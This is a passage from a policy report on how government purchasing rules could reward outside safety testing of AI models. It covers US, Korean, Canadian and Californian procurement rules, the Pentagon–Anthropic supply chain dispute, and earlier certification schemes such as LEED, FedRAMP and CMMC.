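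States could also copy the repeat measurements used in Gujarat. An agency could rerun a random sample of each verifier's tests on a saved copy of the model. It could also plant a fault in a model, as Anthropic's researchers did, and see which licence applicants find it. HB 628 and SB 813 require neither check, although both would let the state ask applicants for evidence of competence. A planted fault might be easier to find than a natural one, but the agency would know that the verifier had found a fault before a court relied on its certificate.

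## Government purchasing of AI

A government that doubts a verifier's certificate can rerun the tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat. When the government is also the customer, it is in a strong position to insist on retesting because it can refuse to buy. So far, though, public buyers mostly ask AI developers for documents. In the best-known dispute of 2026, the Pentagon used its purchasing power to press Anthropic to loosen its safety limits.

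### Where testing enters a purchase

A public agency looks at what is on the market, publishes a tender, scores the bids, signs a contract and uses the product for several years. It can take outside safety testing into account at any of these stages.

| Tool | When it acts | What an untested supplier loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved products | Before any particular tender | Every sale made through the list | The developer may replace the version on the list |
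| Condition of entry | When the agency checks whether a bid is valid | The contract | Too few suppliers may qualify |
| Points in the tender | When the agency scores the bids | Some points | A small number of points rarely changes the winner |
| Right to test | After signature, for as long as the contract lasts | Nothing at first, but payment or the contract if the product fails | The agency needs staff who will use the right |

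Suppose a tax agency pays $10 million a year for a chatbot that answers taxpayers' questions. The agency accepted bids only for chatbots that had undergone an outside evaluation. Six months later the developer replaces the model, so the evaluation describes a product the agency no longer uses. If the contract includes a right to test, the agency can test the new model on the same 5,000 questions and reject the update if wrong answers rise from 1% to 3%. Without that right, the agency probably wouldn't learn of the errors until taxpayers reported them.

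Buyers usually have only the same access to a model as other customers. In Anthropic's experiment with a planted fault, only the team with that level of access failed to find it. An agency can measure how well a model does a particular job, but it would have to ask for a report by specialists with deeper access to learn whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

### What American agencies ask for

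The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, tells federal agencies how to buy AI. In March 2024, under President Biden, its memorandum M-24-10 encouraged agencies buying generative AI to require the results of internal or external testing, including red-teaming. Agencies did not have to do so, and a developer's own tests were enough. In September, OMB issued M-24-18, which gave instructions on AI contracts.

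In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced the Biden memos with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it (Department of Energy, 2026). M-25-21 requires an agency to test "high-impact" AI, such as a system that helps decide who receives benefits, before relying on it. Someone who did not work on the system must also review the agency's assessment, but that reviewer can be another employee of the same agency. If the agency can't inspect a system, it may test it by sending it questions and checking the answers. These duties fall on the agency, so a developer doesn't have to admit outside testers to win the sale.

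In December 2025, OMB added a condition for selling large language models to the federal government, but it concerns truth-seeking and ideological neutrality rather than outside safety testing. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, requires every new federal tender for a large language model to include contract terms on these two principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Where practicable, they should also add the terms to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them.

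Agencies check compliance mainly through documents. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reports that OMB wants agencies to request enough documentation to judge how a vendor manages risk, without demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. There is a good security reason not to spread copies of the weights across the government, but OMB could have asked developers to let evaluators work with the weights on the developers' own premises.

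The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, has tried to write a standard AI clause. The first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contracting officers to put the clause into every tender and contract for AI capabilities. The clause would also have overridden the seller's own commercial terms on AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *AI for Government* (2026). A developer usually puts its acceptable-use rules in those terms, so the government might have been able to disregard those rules.

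Industry objected, and GSA gave way on several points. It extended the comment period to 3 April and postponed the clause to a later update of its main catalogue of contracts, as GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes. The revised draft of 17 June covers only language models and concentrates on protecting government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists its concessions, which include:

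- an exception for trade secrets in the documentation duties;
- a cap on what a contractor owes for decommissioning a system;
- written notice and a chance to fix a breach before the government ends the contract for cause.

Contractors were still sending comments in August. If GSA had to retreat this far over documents and data, a clause requiring outside testing of the model would meet at least as much resistance.

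GSA has moved faster on testing products itself. Its platform, USAi, lets federal staff try models from several companies before their agency buys one. Bordoloi (2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreed to help, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*. GSA expects CAISI to provide tools, advice on choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and hands-on tests in real federal work. ExecutiveGov also lists guidelines for assessing a system before an agency deploys it and ways of measuring its performance afterwards.

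This is external evaluation because neither GSA nor CAISI answers to the developer. The shared platform also saves 25 agencies from each building their own tests. But the published descriptions mention no pass mark, so an agency could apparently buy a model that did badly on USAi or that nobody tried there. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that GSA plans to start charging for the platform, which was free at first. Agencies that would have experimented for free may use it less.

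### Pre-release testing and federal contracts

No order published in 2026 makes pre-release testing a condition of selling to the federal government. The most likely place for such a rule was Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the government sets through a classified process. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

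The order gives participants no advantage in tenders and does not penalise companies that stay out. It also rules out using this part to create a mandatory licence for new models. In return for taking part, a developer works with officials to choose the partners that get early access, and may learn how its model did on the classified tests.

The framework might contain more, but it isn't public. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) adds in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

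There may therefore be an unwritten link between participation and federal contracts. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* warns that companies holding federal contracts may find participation an unofficial requirement. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 5 August 2026) describes technology companies pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) sees no legal basis for the process, only government pressure and the companies' likely judgement that resisting would be worse for them than complying. She points to an export control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days and to a restricted two-week rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Neither was a purchasing decision, so the companies may have cooperated for reasons largely unrelated to contracts.

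An unwritten condition can influence the largest developers, which talk to the White House often enough to know what it wants. A smaller company can't tell whether it will lose a contract by skipping the review. Outsiders also can't judge whether the pressure led to any testing that would not have happened anyway.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the four voluntary layers of controls and audits in the September accord, none of which concerns contracts. The signatories have since agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and hold a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, a Romanian report that cites Reuters. An agency could turn these promises into duties by asking bidders for the auditor's report.

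### South Korea, Canada and California

South Korea has gone further in law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has two articles that favour checked products in public buying, both limited to "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending:

- Under Article 30, state bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority consideration to products that have been through verification or certification of their safety and reliability.
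- Under Article 35, they must give the same priority to products whose effects on people's basic rights someone has assessed.

Article 30 is the closest any of these countries comes to a purchasing preference for outside testing. Article 35 is weaker because a company may do the assessment itself. The legislature did not give "priority consideration" a numerical weight in either article. In the earlier tender, five points for an evaluation raised a score of 76 to a winning 81. A Korean official, however, could consider the certified product first, find it slightly more expensive and buy the other one, and a losing bidder would struggle to prove that the official broke the law. General-purpose chatbots also fall outside both articles unless a state body uses them in one of the listed fields.

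Canada relies on duties that bind its own departments. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support official decisions about people and businesses, and sorts them into four levels of impact. For all but the lowest level, the department must have qualified experts review the system before using it, and publish the review or a plain-language summary. The experts can come from universities, non-profit organisations, other parts of government or a specialist contractor. A department that uses proprietary software must also keep the right to access and test it when an audit, investigation or court case requires this.

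The Canadian rule avoids the main problem with California's verification law, because the department chooses the reviewer and the developer can't offer the reviewer repeat business. The public also sees at least a summary of the review, which no American verification law guarantees. But the rule covers only specific systems used for official decisions, such as sorting visa applications. It doesn't cover the underlying general model when staff use it to draft letters, or any product the government doesn't buy.

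California Governor Newsom signed an order on AI purchasing in March 2026, six months before his order on verifiers. The March order told state agencies to develop certifications in which suppliers would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. These certifications have some value because a supplier that makes a false statement to win a contract takes a legal risk. But suppliers write them, and no outsider has to test whether the safeguards work. The state could add outside testing cheaply now that SB 813 will give it a list of independent verifiers.

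### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, but the two sides later disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). When talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, and he issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March 2026. The government normally reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The label allows the Pentagon to bar its contractors from using the company's products in their military work.

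The Pentagon's argument is about reliability. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development. If the companies that supply the military can't use the software for what it needs, he said, "then they're a risk to our supply chain". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reports the interview, also notes that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. That can support either side, since the models evidently worked, but a military that depends on them has more to lose if the supplier objects during an operation.

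Anthropic says the government punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety. It also describes its restrictions more narrowly than Michael does, as limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Most accounts of the negotiations mention only those two limits.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed:

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
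|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Position in November | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The designation is in force |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. Circuit's majority found that the designation resulted from the company's refusal of a contract term and had no connection to its advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had skipped legally required procedures before the designation but treated this as a harmless error.

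The evidence the D.C. Circuit relied on matters to anyone who wants developers to build safeguards. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malicious intent.

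Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the designation as binding until the full court takes the case.

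The dispute was about limits on use, so it is only indirect evidence about testing. But testers of safeguards give a model credit for refusing dangerous requests, and here a court counted refusals against the supplier. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar point in a brief supporting Anthropic, arguing that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They include senior figures from the Biden administration, who had political reasons to object, but others served under Republicans.

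For most kinds of testing, the conflict is smaller than it looks. A developer can give the military a version that answers questions about weapons and still train the public version to refuse them, and an evaluator can test each against its own standard. The conflict is harder to resolve when a developer wants to apply a limit to every customer, as Anthropic did. A buyer that rewards testing in one contract and punishes such limits in another gives developers conflicting incentives, and the punishment in Anthropic's case was far larger than any reward on offer.

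Anthropic did not give in to the pressure, but other vendors may have. The Pentagon has reached an agreement with eight AI vendors on using their products in classified settings, and the limits those vendors accepted or gave up would be the best evidence of whether the pressure affected them. California responded to the dispute in its March purchasing order, which lets the state do its own review of a federal supply chain designation before deciding whether to stop buying from the designated company.

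### How much the contracts are worth

In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. The ceiling is the most the government may spend, and it need not spend the full amount. These sums are tiny compared with what the developers now earn. Reuters put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July 2026 (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). Axios put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026). Both reports relied on unnamed sources, so the last column is approximate.

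| Developer | Contract ceiling | Yearly revenue | Ceiling as a share of one year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $200 million | $65 billion | 0.31% |
| OpenAI | $200 million | $70 billion | 0.29% |
| Google (all of Alphabet) | $200 million | About $400 billion | 0.05% |

Anthropic's agreement was to run for two years, which halves its share to about 0.15%. The civilian deals were smaller still. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1. At that price, the companies must want something other than revenue, such as a foothold among millions of federal employees or goodwill in Washington.

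Whether a developer will accept a test, however, depends on how the government business at stake compares with the cost of the test, not with the developer's total revenue. Suppose the Pentagon contract brings in $100 million a year and the developer keeps a fifth, or $20 million, as profit. In the earlier example, the developer refused a $6 million testing programme unless government sales brought in another $2.3 million. If testing is a condition of entry, the whole $20 million is at stake, so the developer accepts easily. If testing only earns a preference that raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, the preference is worth $2 million, slightly less than the developer needs.

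The answer changes if testing delays a release. Suppose a new model would add 5% to revenue of $65 billion, or $3.25 billion a year. Waiting 30 days would cost about $267 million in sales and $53 million in profit at the same margin. The contract covers the evaluators' fees several times over but less than half of the loss from a month's delay. A buyer can reasonably ask a frontier developer for evaluation that runs alongside its release plans, but should not expect a contract of this size to persuade the developer to delay a release.

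Government purchasing has more leverage over small suppliers. For a company with $50 million in revenue, a $5 million contract is equivalent to a tenth of that revenue. Many such companies sell public bodies a product built on a larger developer's model, which they can't open to testers. If the agency demands an evaluation of the underlying model, the small company has to persuade a developer such as OpenAI or Google to cooperate, and it may lose the bid if the developer refuses. The requirement usefully favors developers that already have evaluations to share, but some of the burden falls on a company with no control over the model.

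### Hospitals, schools and banks

Supporters of using government purchasing as an incentive can answer that the contract itself is only part of the reward. Hospitals, schools and banks may treat a government's choice as a sign that a product is safe, and they buy much more AI than the Pentagon does. If approval moved just 1% of Anthropic's revenue, it would be worth $650 million a year, more than three times the contract's ceiling.

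The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the closest thing to a test of whether other buyers follow the government's judgement, although it involved disapproval rather than approval. Anthropic claims that its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in missed business and damaged its reputation, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No court has confirmed that estimate, and much of the loss would come from military contractors obeying instructions that don't apply to other buyers, such as hospitals. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion within five months of the designation. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares on Nasdaq, the most any company has raised in a listing. Its customers and investors evidently didn't take the Pentagon's label as a general verdict on the product, or they thought other advantages outweighed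 it.

Government approval could still matter more than its disapproval did, because commercial buyers knew the disapproval came from a political quarrel. Buyers could more easily trust a certificate from a technical agency such as CAISI. The certificate would help most where buyers have little expertise of their own. A small school district, for example, can't test a chatbot for harmful advice. California lets school districts buy through many state contracts, so a condition the state imposed on its suppliers would reach schools directly. A certificate would help less at large banks, which have staff who assess suppliers, as their regulators expect. A federal test of how well an assistant summarises documents also would not show a hospital how often it gives a wrong dose.

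Spillover is likely to be weakest for the dangers that frontier evaluators worry about most. A hospital has good reason to care whether its AI assistant harms patients, but it gains little from choosing a developer whose model refuses to help strangers make a pathogen. Governments are among the few buyers that care about harm to the public as a whole, so they may have to pay for testing for these dangers themselves.

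The White House could widen its influence through the Department of Homeland Security, which the June order requires to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order doesn't require the developers of those models to have gone through the 30-day review. If the department offered only models whose developers had, it would turn the voluntary framework into a list of approved products for thousands of buyers that can't test the models themselves.

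## What purchasing rules did in other fields

A government that insists on certified products usually hopes that private buyers will follow. Governments have tried this in other industries for more than 40 years. Their rules can change what suppliers do to win government business, and they can also change what everyone else builds or buys. Researchers have measured the effect on everyone else carefully in only one of these six cases:

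| Case | Start | What the government required | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green city buildings, California | By 2008 | New city buildings must meet a green standard | A non-profit council |
| Airbags in US federal cars | 1985 | Some of the fleet must have driver airbags | Federal officials, from crash records |
| Energy Star computers, US | 1993 | Agencies must buy computers with the label | The manufacturer, until 2011 |
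| FedRAMP, US | 2011 | Cloud services need security approval | An accredited assessor, then officials |
| Cyber Essentials, UK | 2014 | Suppliers handling personal or financial data need a certificate | A certification body |
| CMMC, US | 2025 | Defence contractors must show that they protect sensitive information | The contractor, with outside assessment on hold |

### Green buildings in California

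LEED, the green-building certificate that Fathom cites as a model for AI verification, gives a building points for features ranging from bicycle racks to cleaning up polluted land. By 2008, dozens of California cities had adopted green building policies, but most applied only to the city's own buildings and not to private developers.

Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, tested whether private developers followed anyway, using data on 735 Californian cities from 2001 to 2008. The cities with policies were larger, richer and greener than the rest, so a direct comparison would have been misleading. Instead, they matched these cities with others that had a similar population and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among their cars, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment. They left out the state's four largest cities, which had no suitable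 match, and compared 26 cities with a policy to 180 without one.

A city with a policy gained 2.1 more private LEED registrations than its matched cities for each year since the policy began. Simcoe and Toffel describe this as a 30% increase over the average of 7.4 registrations per city for the whole period. The policies added only 0.56 registrations a year for government buildings, so private registrations rose nearly four times as much. The number of local architects, contractors and other professionals who passed the LEED exam also rose by 9.2 a year, or 22%, although this result is only weakly significant.

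Neighbouring cities without policies of their own gained too, with 12% more private registrations and 10% more accredited professionals. This makes it less likely that the main result came from city officials giving green projects faster permits, because officials in those cities had no policy to promote.

The study supports a causal effect but does not prove one. When Simcoe and Toffel compared trends before and after each policy, the increase in the adopting cities was no longer statistically significant, though the increase in neighbouring cities was. Professionals in the neighbouring cities had also begun seeking accreditation at a faster rate before the policies took effect, perhaps because public debate had alerted them. The study counts certificates and does not measure how much energy the buildings saved.

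Simcoe and Toffel think the policies worked because city contracts guaranteed some green building work. Without that guarantee, architects did not want to train until there was work, and developers did not want to build green until local architects knew how. The effect was no stronger in greener cities, so the policies probably did more than make people aware of LEED. It was also no weaker in large cities, so they probably did not work by making small markets more competitive. In a further test, each additional private registration led about three more professionals to seek accreditation, and more professionals led to more registrations.

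Participating was also cheap. The exam cost about $350, certifying a building cost about $2,000 in fees, and the extra design and paperwork cost roughly $30,000 for a typical project. Developers could recover these costs because certified buildings rented for 3–5% more.

### Computers and cars

In his order of 21 April 1993, *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (Federal Register, 1993), President Clinton wrote that the federal government, as the world's largest purchaser of computer equipment, could "greatly accelerate" the move to energy-efficient machines. According to *Specifying energy efficiency to stimulate the market*, all microcomputers, monitors and associated printers that agencies bought after 18 October 1993 had to meet the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s Energy Star requirements.

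The Energy Star label was easy for computer manufacturers to earn. They signed an agreement with the EPA to make machines that used less power, and laptops already had power-saving features to preserve their batteries. The EPA's *Purchasing An Energy Star Computer* promised savings "with no sacrifice in performance or cost" and told officials to buy an unlabelled machine if no labelled one could do the job.

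Manufacturers had little reason to keep a less efficient version for private customers, so the order could have changed what everyone bought even if other buyers didn't care about the label. But the order applied to every agency at once, and manufacturers had already begun to sign up, so there is no comparison group to show how much difference it made. Simcoe and Toffel cite a 2003 paper that credits the federal preference with encouraging innovation in efficient electronics, but that is weaker evidence than their own matched comparison.

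For years the EPA largely relied on manufacturers' own claims when it awarded the Energy Star label. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, applied for the label for 20 invented products and obtained it for 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. From 2011 the EPA required tests in recognised laboratories and outside certification. By then federal agencies had been using the label to choose products for 17 years, so a purchasing rule can make a certificate popular long before anyone checks that it is reliable.

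The airbag purchase was much smaller. In February 1985 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole accepted delivery of Ford Tempo sedans with driver airbags, part of an order of 5,000 for the federal fleet. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) paid to equip them. In *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*, Dole (1985) said she hoped the programme would encourage manufacturers to offer the airbag to "anyone who wants to buy it." GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) had found that NHTSA was entitled to encourage other fleet owners to order such cars.

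Only Ford had bid, which left the government with little bargaining power. Although the government was buying about 50,000 vehicles a year, it bought no airbag cars the next year because it could not agree on a price with Ford, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). A later $12 million contract for 1,500 cars brought the total to 6,500, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*.

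Some private buyers followed. Ford began to offer airbags as an option, and the insurer Travelers bought almost 2,000 Tempos with them for its own fleet. But Dole had signed an order in July 1984 requiring driver airbags or automatic seat belts in all new cars by 1989, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004). Manufacturers had to prepare for that deadline whatever the government bought, so nobody can separate the purchase's effect from the mandate's.

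The purchase did produce useful evidence about airbags. By July 1987, the cars and 539 police cars that NHTSA had fitted with airbags had covered more than 200 million miles. *Occupant Injury Patterns in Crashes with Airbag Equipped Government Sponsored Cars* reports that 103 of the 112 drivers whose airbags deployed had minor injuries or none. By March 1989 there had been 167 such crashes, none with severe or critical injuries, and NHTSA (1989) knew of no airbag that had failed to deploy as designed. Opponents had called airbags unreliable, and they could not easily dismiss these records from ordinary driving.

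### Approval for cloud services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves the security of cloud services, which store and process data on a supplier's computers. Under the traditional route, the supplier documents its controls, an accredited outside firm tests them, and officials review the results. Other agencies can then reuse the approval instead of repeating the process. In practice, a supplier without approval can sell little to federal agencies.

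The supplier also needed an agency to sponsor it, which created the same kind of stand-off as in green building. Agencies had little reason to sponsor a product they could not yet use, and small suppliers without federal customers struggled to find a sponsor. FedScoop (2025) calls sponsorship "often expensive and time-consuming."

There is no good official figure for the full cost of FedRAMP authorization. An unsigned web page, *FedRAMP History and the Road to 20x*, puts it at $1 million to $3 million, which is plausible, but the source is weak. At $2 million, a supplier with a 20% profit margin needs $10 million in federal sales to break even. A large company can absorb that cost, but a start-up may have to give up on federal customers. In 2026 FedRAMP asked for comments on collecting and sharing cost information, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization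 Process*.

The government estimates that the average FedRAMP approval time recently fell from over a year to about five weeks (Nextgov, *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year*, 2025). FedRAMP approved 49 services in fiscal year 2024 and, by its own count, 118 in the first ten months of fiscal 2025 (FedRAMP, 2025). The total number of approved services passed 500 in 2026 (MeriTalk, *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services*, 2026).

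These figures somewhat overstate the reform's effect. FedRAMP measures the time from submission to approval, which leaves out the months a supplier spends preparing. Suppliers had submitted only 69 applications by the traditional route in those ten months, compared with a previous record of 67 in a full year. Most of the jump in approvals therefore seems to have come from clearing a backlog, although the record number of applications suggests that some suppliers found the programme more attractive.

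A new route, FedRAMP 20x, removes the need for a sponsor and automates much of the assessment (FedTech, *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services*, 2026). Suppliers can increasingly reuse evidence prepared for commercial security standards, which should help smaller ones, according to *FedRAMP 20x* by Frazier & Deeter, an audit firm with a commercial interest in the programme. The firm also notes that FedRAMP gives priority to AI services. Approval shows how well an AI company protects the government's data but does not assess what its model can do.

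Nobody seems to have compared approved services with similar unapproved ones, so the counts do not show whether FedRAMP prevents breaches. Contracts have extended its standard beyond federal agencies by requiring defence contractors that store certain military information in the cloud to use a provider with equivalent security.

### The Pentagon's retreat from outside assessment

Defence contractors hold engineering drawings and other information that is sensitive but not classified. For years they had to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST, but the Pentagon largely took their word that they did. In 2019 its inspector general reported that the contractors it had audited did not consistently meet the requirements. The Pentagon responded in 2020 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which was to make outside assessment a condition of many contracts.

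A 2021 review cut the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification programme (CMMC) from five levels to three and let more contractors assess themselves, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). Self-assessment became a contract condition on 10 November 2025, and outside assessment was due to follow a year later. Secureframe reports that the Pentagon estimated about 95% of mid-level contractors would have needed outside assessment.

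The Pentagon suspended Phase 2 of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) on 13 July 2026, before it began. It argued that the cost of compliance was driving innovative companies out of defence work, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026). Contracting officers were then told in a memo of 3 September to remove requirements for outside assessment. The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses when it asked for comments, and over half supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). The contractors who replied would have paid for the assessments, so this support is unsurprising.

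Small defense contractors' complaint about cost is still credible. The Pentagon put the price of an outside assessment at about $105,000 to $118,000, according to GovEvents' *Tracking the Rollout of CMMC*. At a congressional hearing on 18 November, the head of SmartCert, a company of five people, said it had been quoted just under $200,000, or about $40,000 per employee, for preparation, assessment and any repairs (MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*). Other witnesses complained that the Pentagon marks too much information as sensitive, which brings companies into the programme unnecessarily. The SmartCert witness wanted a clearer decision about which information needs the standard, not a lower standard.

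Few contractors had obtained a certificate before the pause. About six months before the deadline, Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* (2026) put the share at 1.4%. Infonaligy, which sells compliance services, blamed a shortage of assessors. *CMMC Bottleneck*, from another vendor, ISI, calculates that assessors were working at only 8% of capacity and says most contractors were not ready. Both vendors want contractors to hire them, but the capacity figure is hard to reconcile with a shortage. Many contractors may also have guessed, correctly, that a programme with a history of delays would be delayed again.

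The rule still had some effect on private contracts. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports on a summer 2026 survey in which 78.2% of contractors were continuing towards certification or already had it, and 21.9% had delayed or slowed down. Only 23.3% of the main contractors planned to relax their requirements for subcontractors. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells CMMC assessments, and companies that value certification were probably more likely to answer.

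The return to self-assessment leaves enforcement mainly to lawsuits filed after contractors have allegedly broken the rules. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two related aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government accused them of lacking security controls and making inaccurate assessments between 2018 and 2024. If the allegations are right, the companies were paid for almost seven years while failing to meet requirements that an outside assessor could have checked at the start.

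The Pentagon withdrew its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requirement before it took effect, so there is no evidence from it on whether outside assessment improves security. A purchasing condition can fail, as this one did, when the buyer needs its suppliers more than it wants them certified.

### A cheap certificate in Britain

The UK's Cyber Essentials is much simpler. It covers five basic controls, such as firewalls and prompt software updates, and a company needs a current certificate to bid for government contracts that involve handling personal or financial data. For the basic certificate, a company answers questions about its own systems and a certification body checks the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus covers the same controls but adds independent testing, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Companies renew either certificate every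 year.

Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials* lists the basic certificate at £320 to £600 and Plus from about £2,000. The scheme issued its 100,000th certificate after about eight years and almost 90,000 more in the next two, according to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*. These totals include lapsed certificates and probably count a company again each time it renews, so the number of certified companies is much lower.

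The official impact evaluation of Cyber Essentials relies heavily on the opinions of certified organisations. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) notes that 80% of them agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. These organisations had paid for the certificate, so their opinion is weak evidence that it works.

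The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance, up from an earlier 80%. The gap is large and basic controls do stop common attacks, so the controls probably explain some of it. But the most careful organisations are also the most likely to seek a certificate. Many certified companies get the insurance free with the certificate, and some may not claim because they forget they have it. A fair test would compare companies that certified only because a contract required it with similar companies that faced no such requirement.

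Private companies have copied the rule. One of the UK's largest wealth managers asked more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, which requires an outside test, and NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* reports about 80% fewer security incidents. This case study has no comparison group either. Several major banks have also agreed to promote the certificate in their supply chains. Buyers can demand a test much more easily when it costs £2,000 than when it costs $100,000.

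### Would this work for frontier AI?

Purchasing rules most easily make a certificate common when the test is cheap and well established, many suppliers can meet it, and the government buys a large share of the product, but frontier AI meets few of these conditions.

Testing is cheap only for the largest companies. The $6 million programme in the earlier example would cost about 0.01% of Anthropic's yearly revenue, although a delayed release could cost far more. A small company that builds on someone else's model cannot spread the cost over so much revenue, and would be in the same position as SmartCert.

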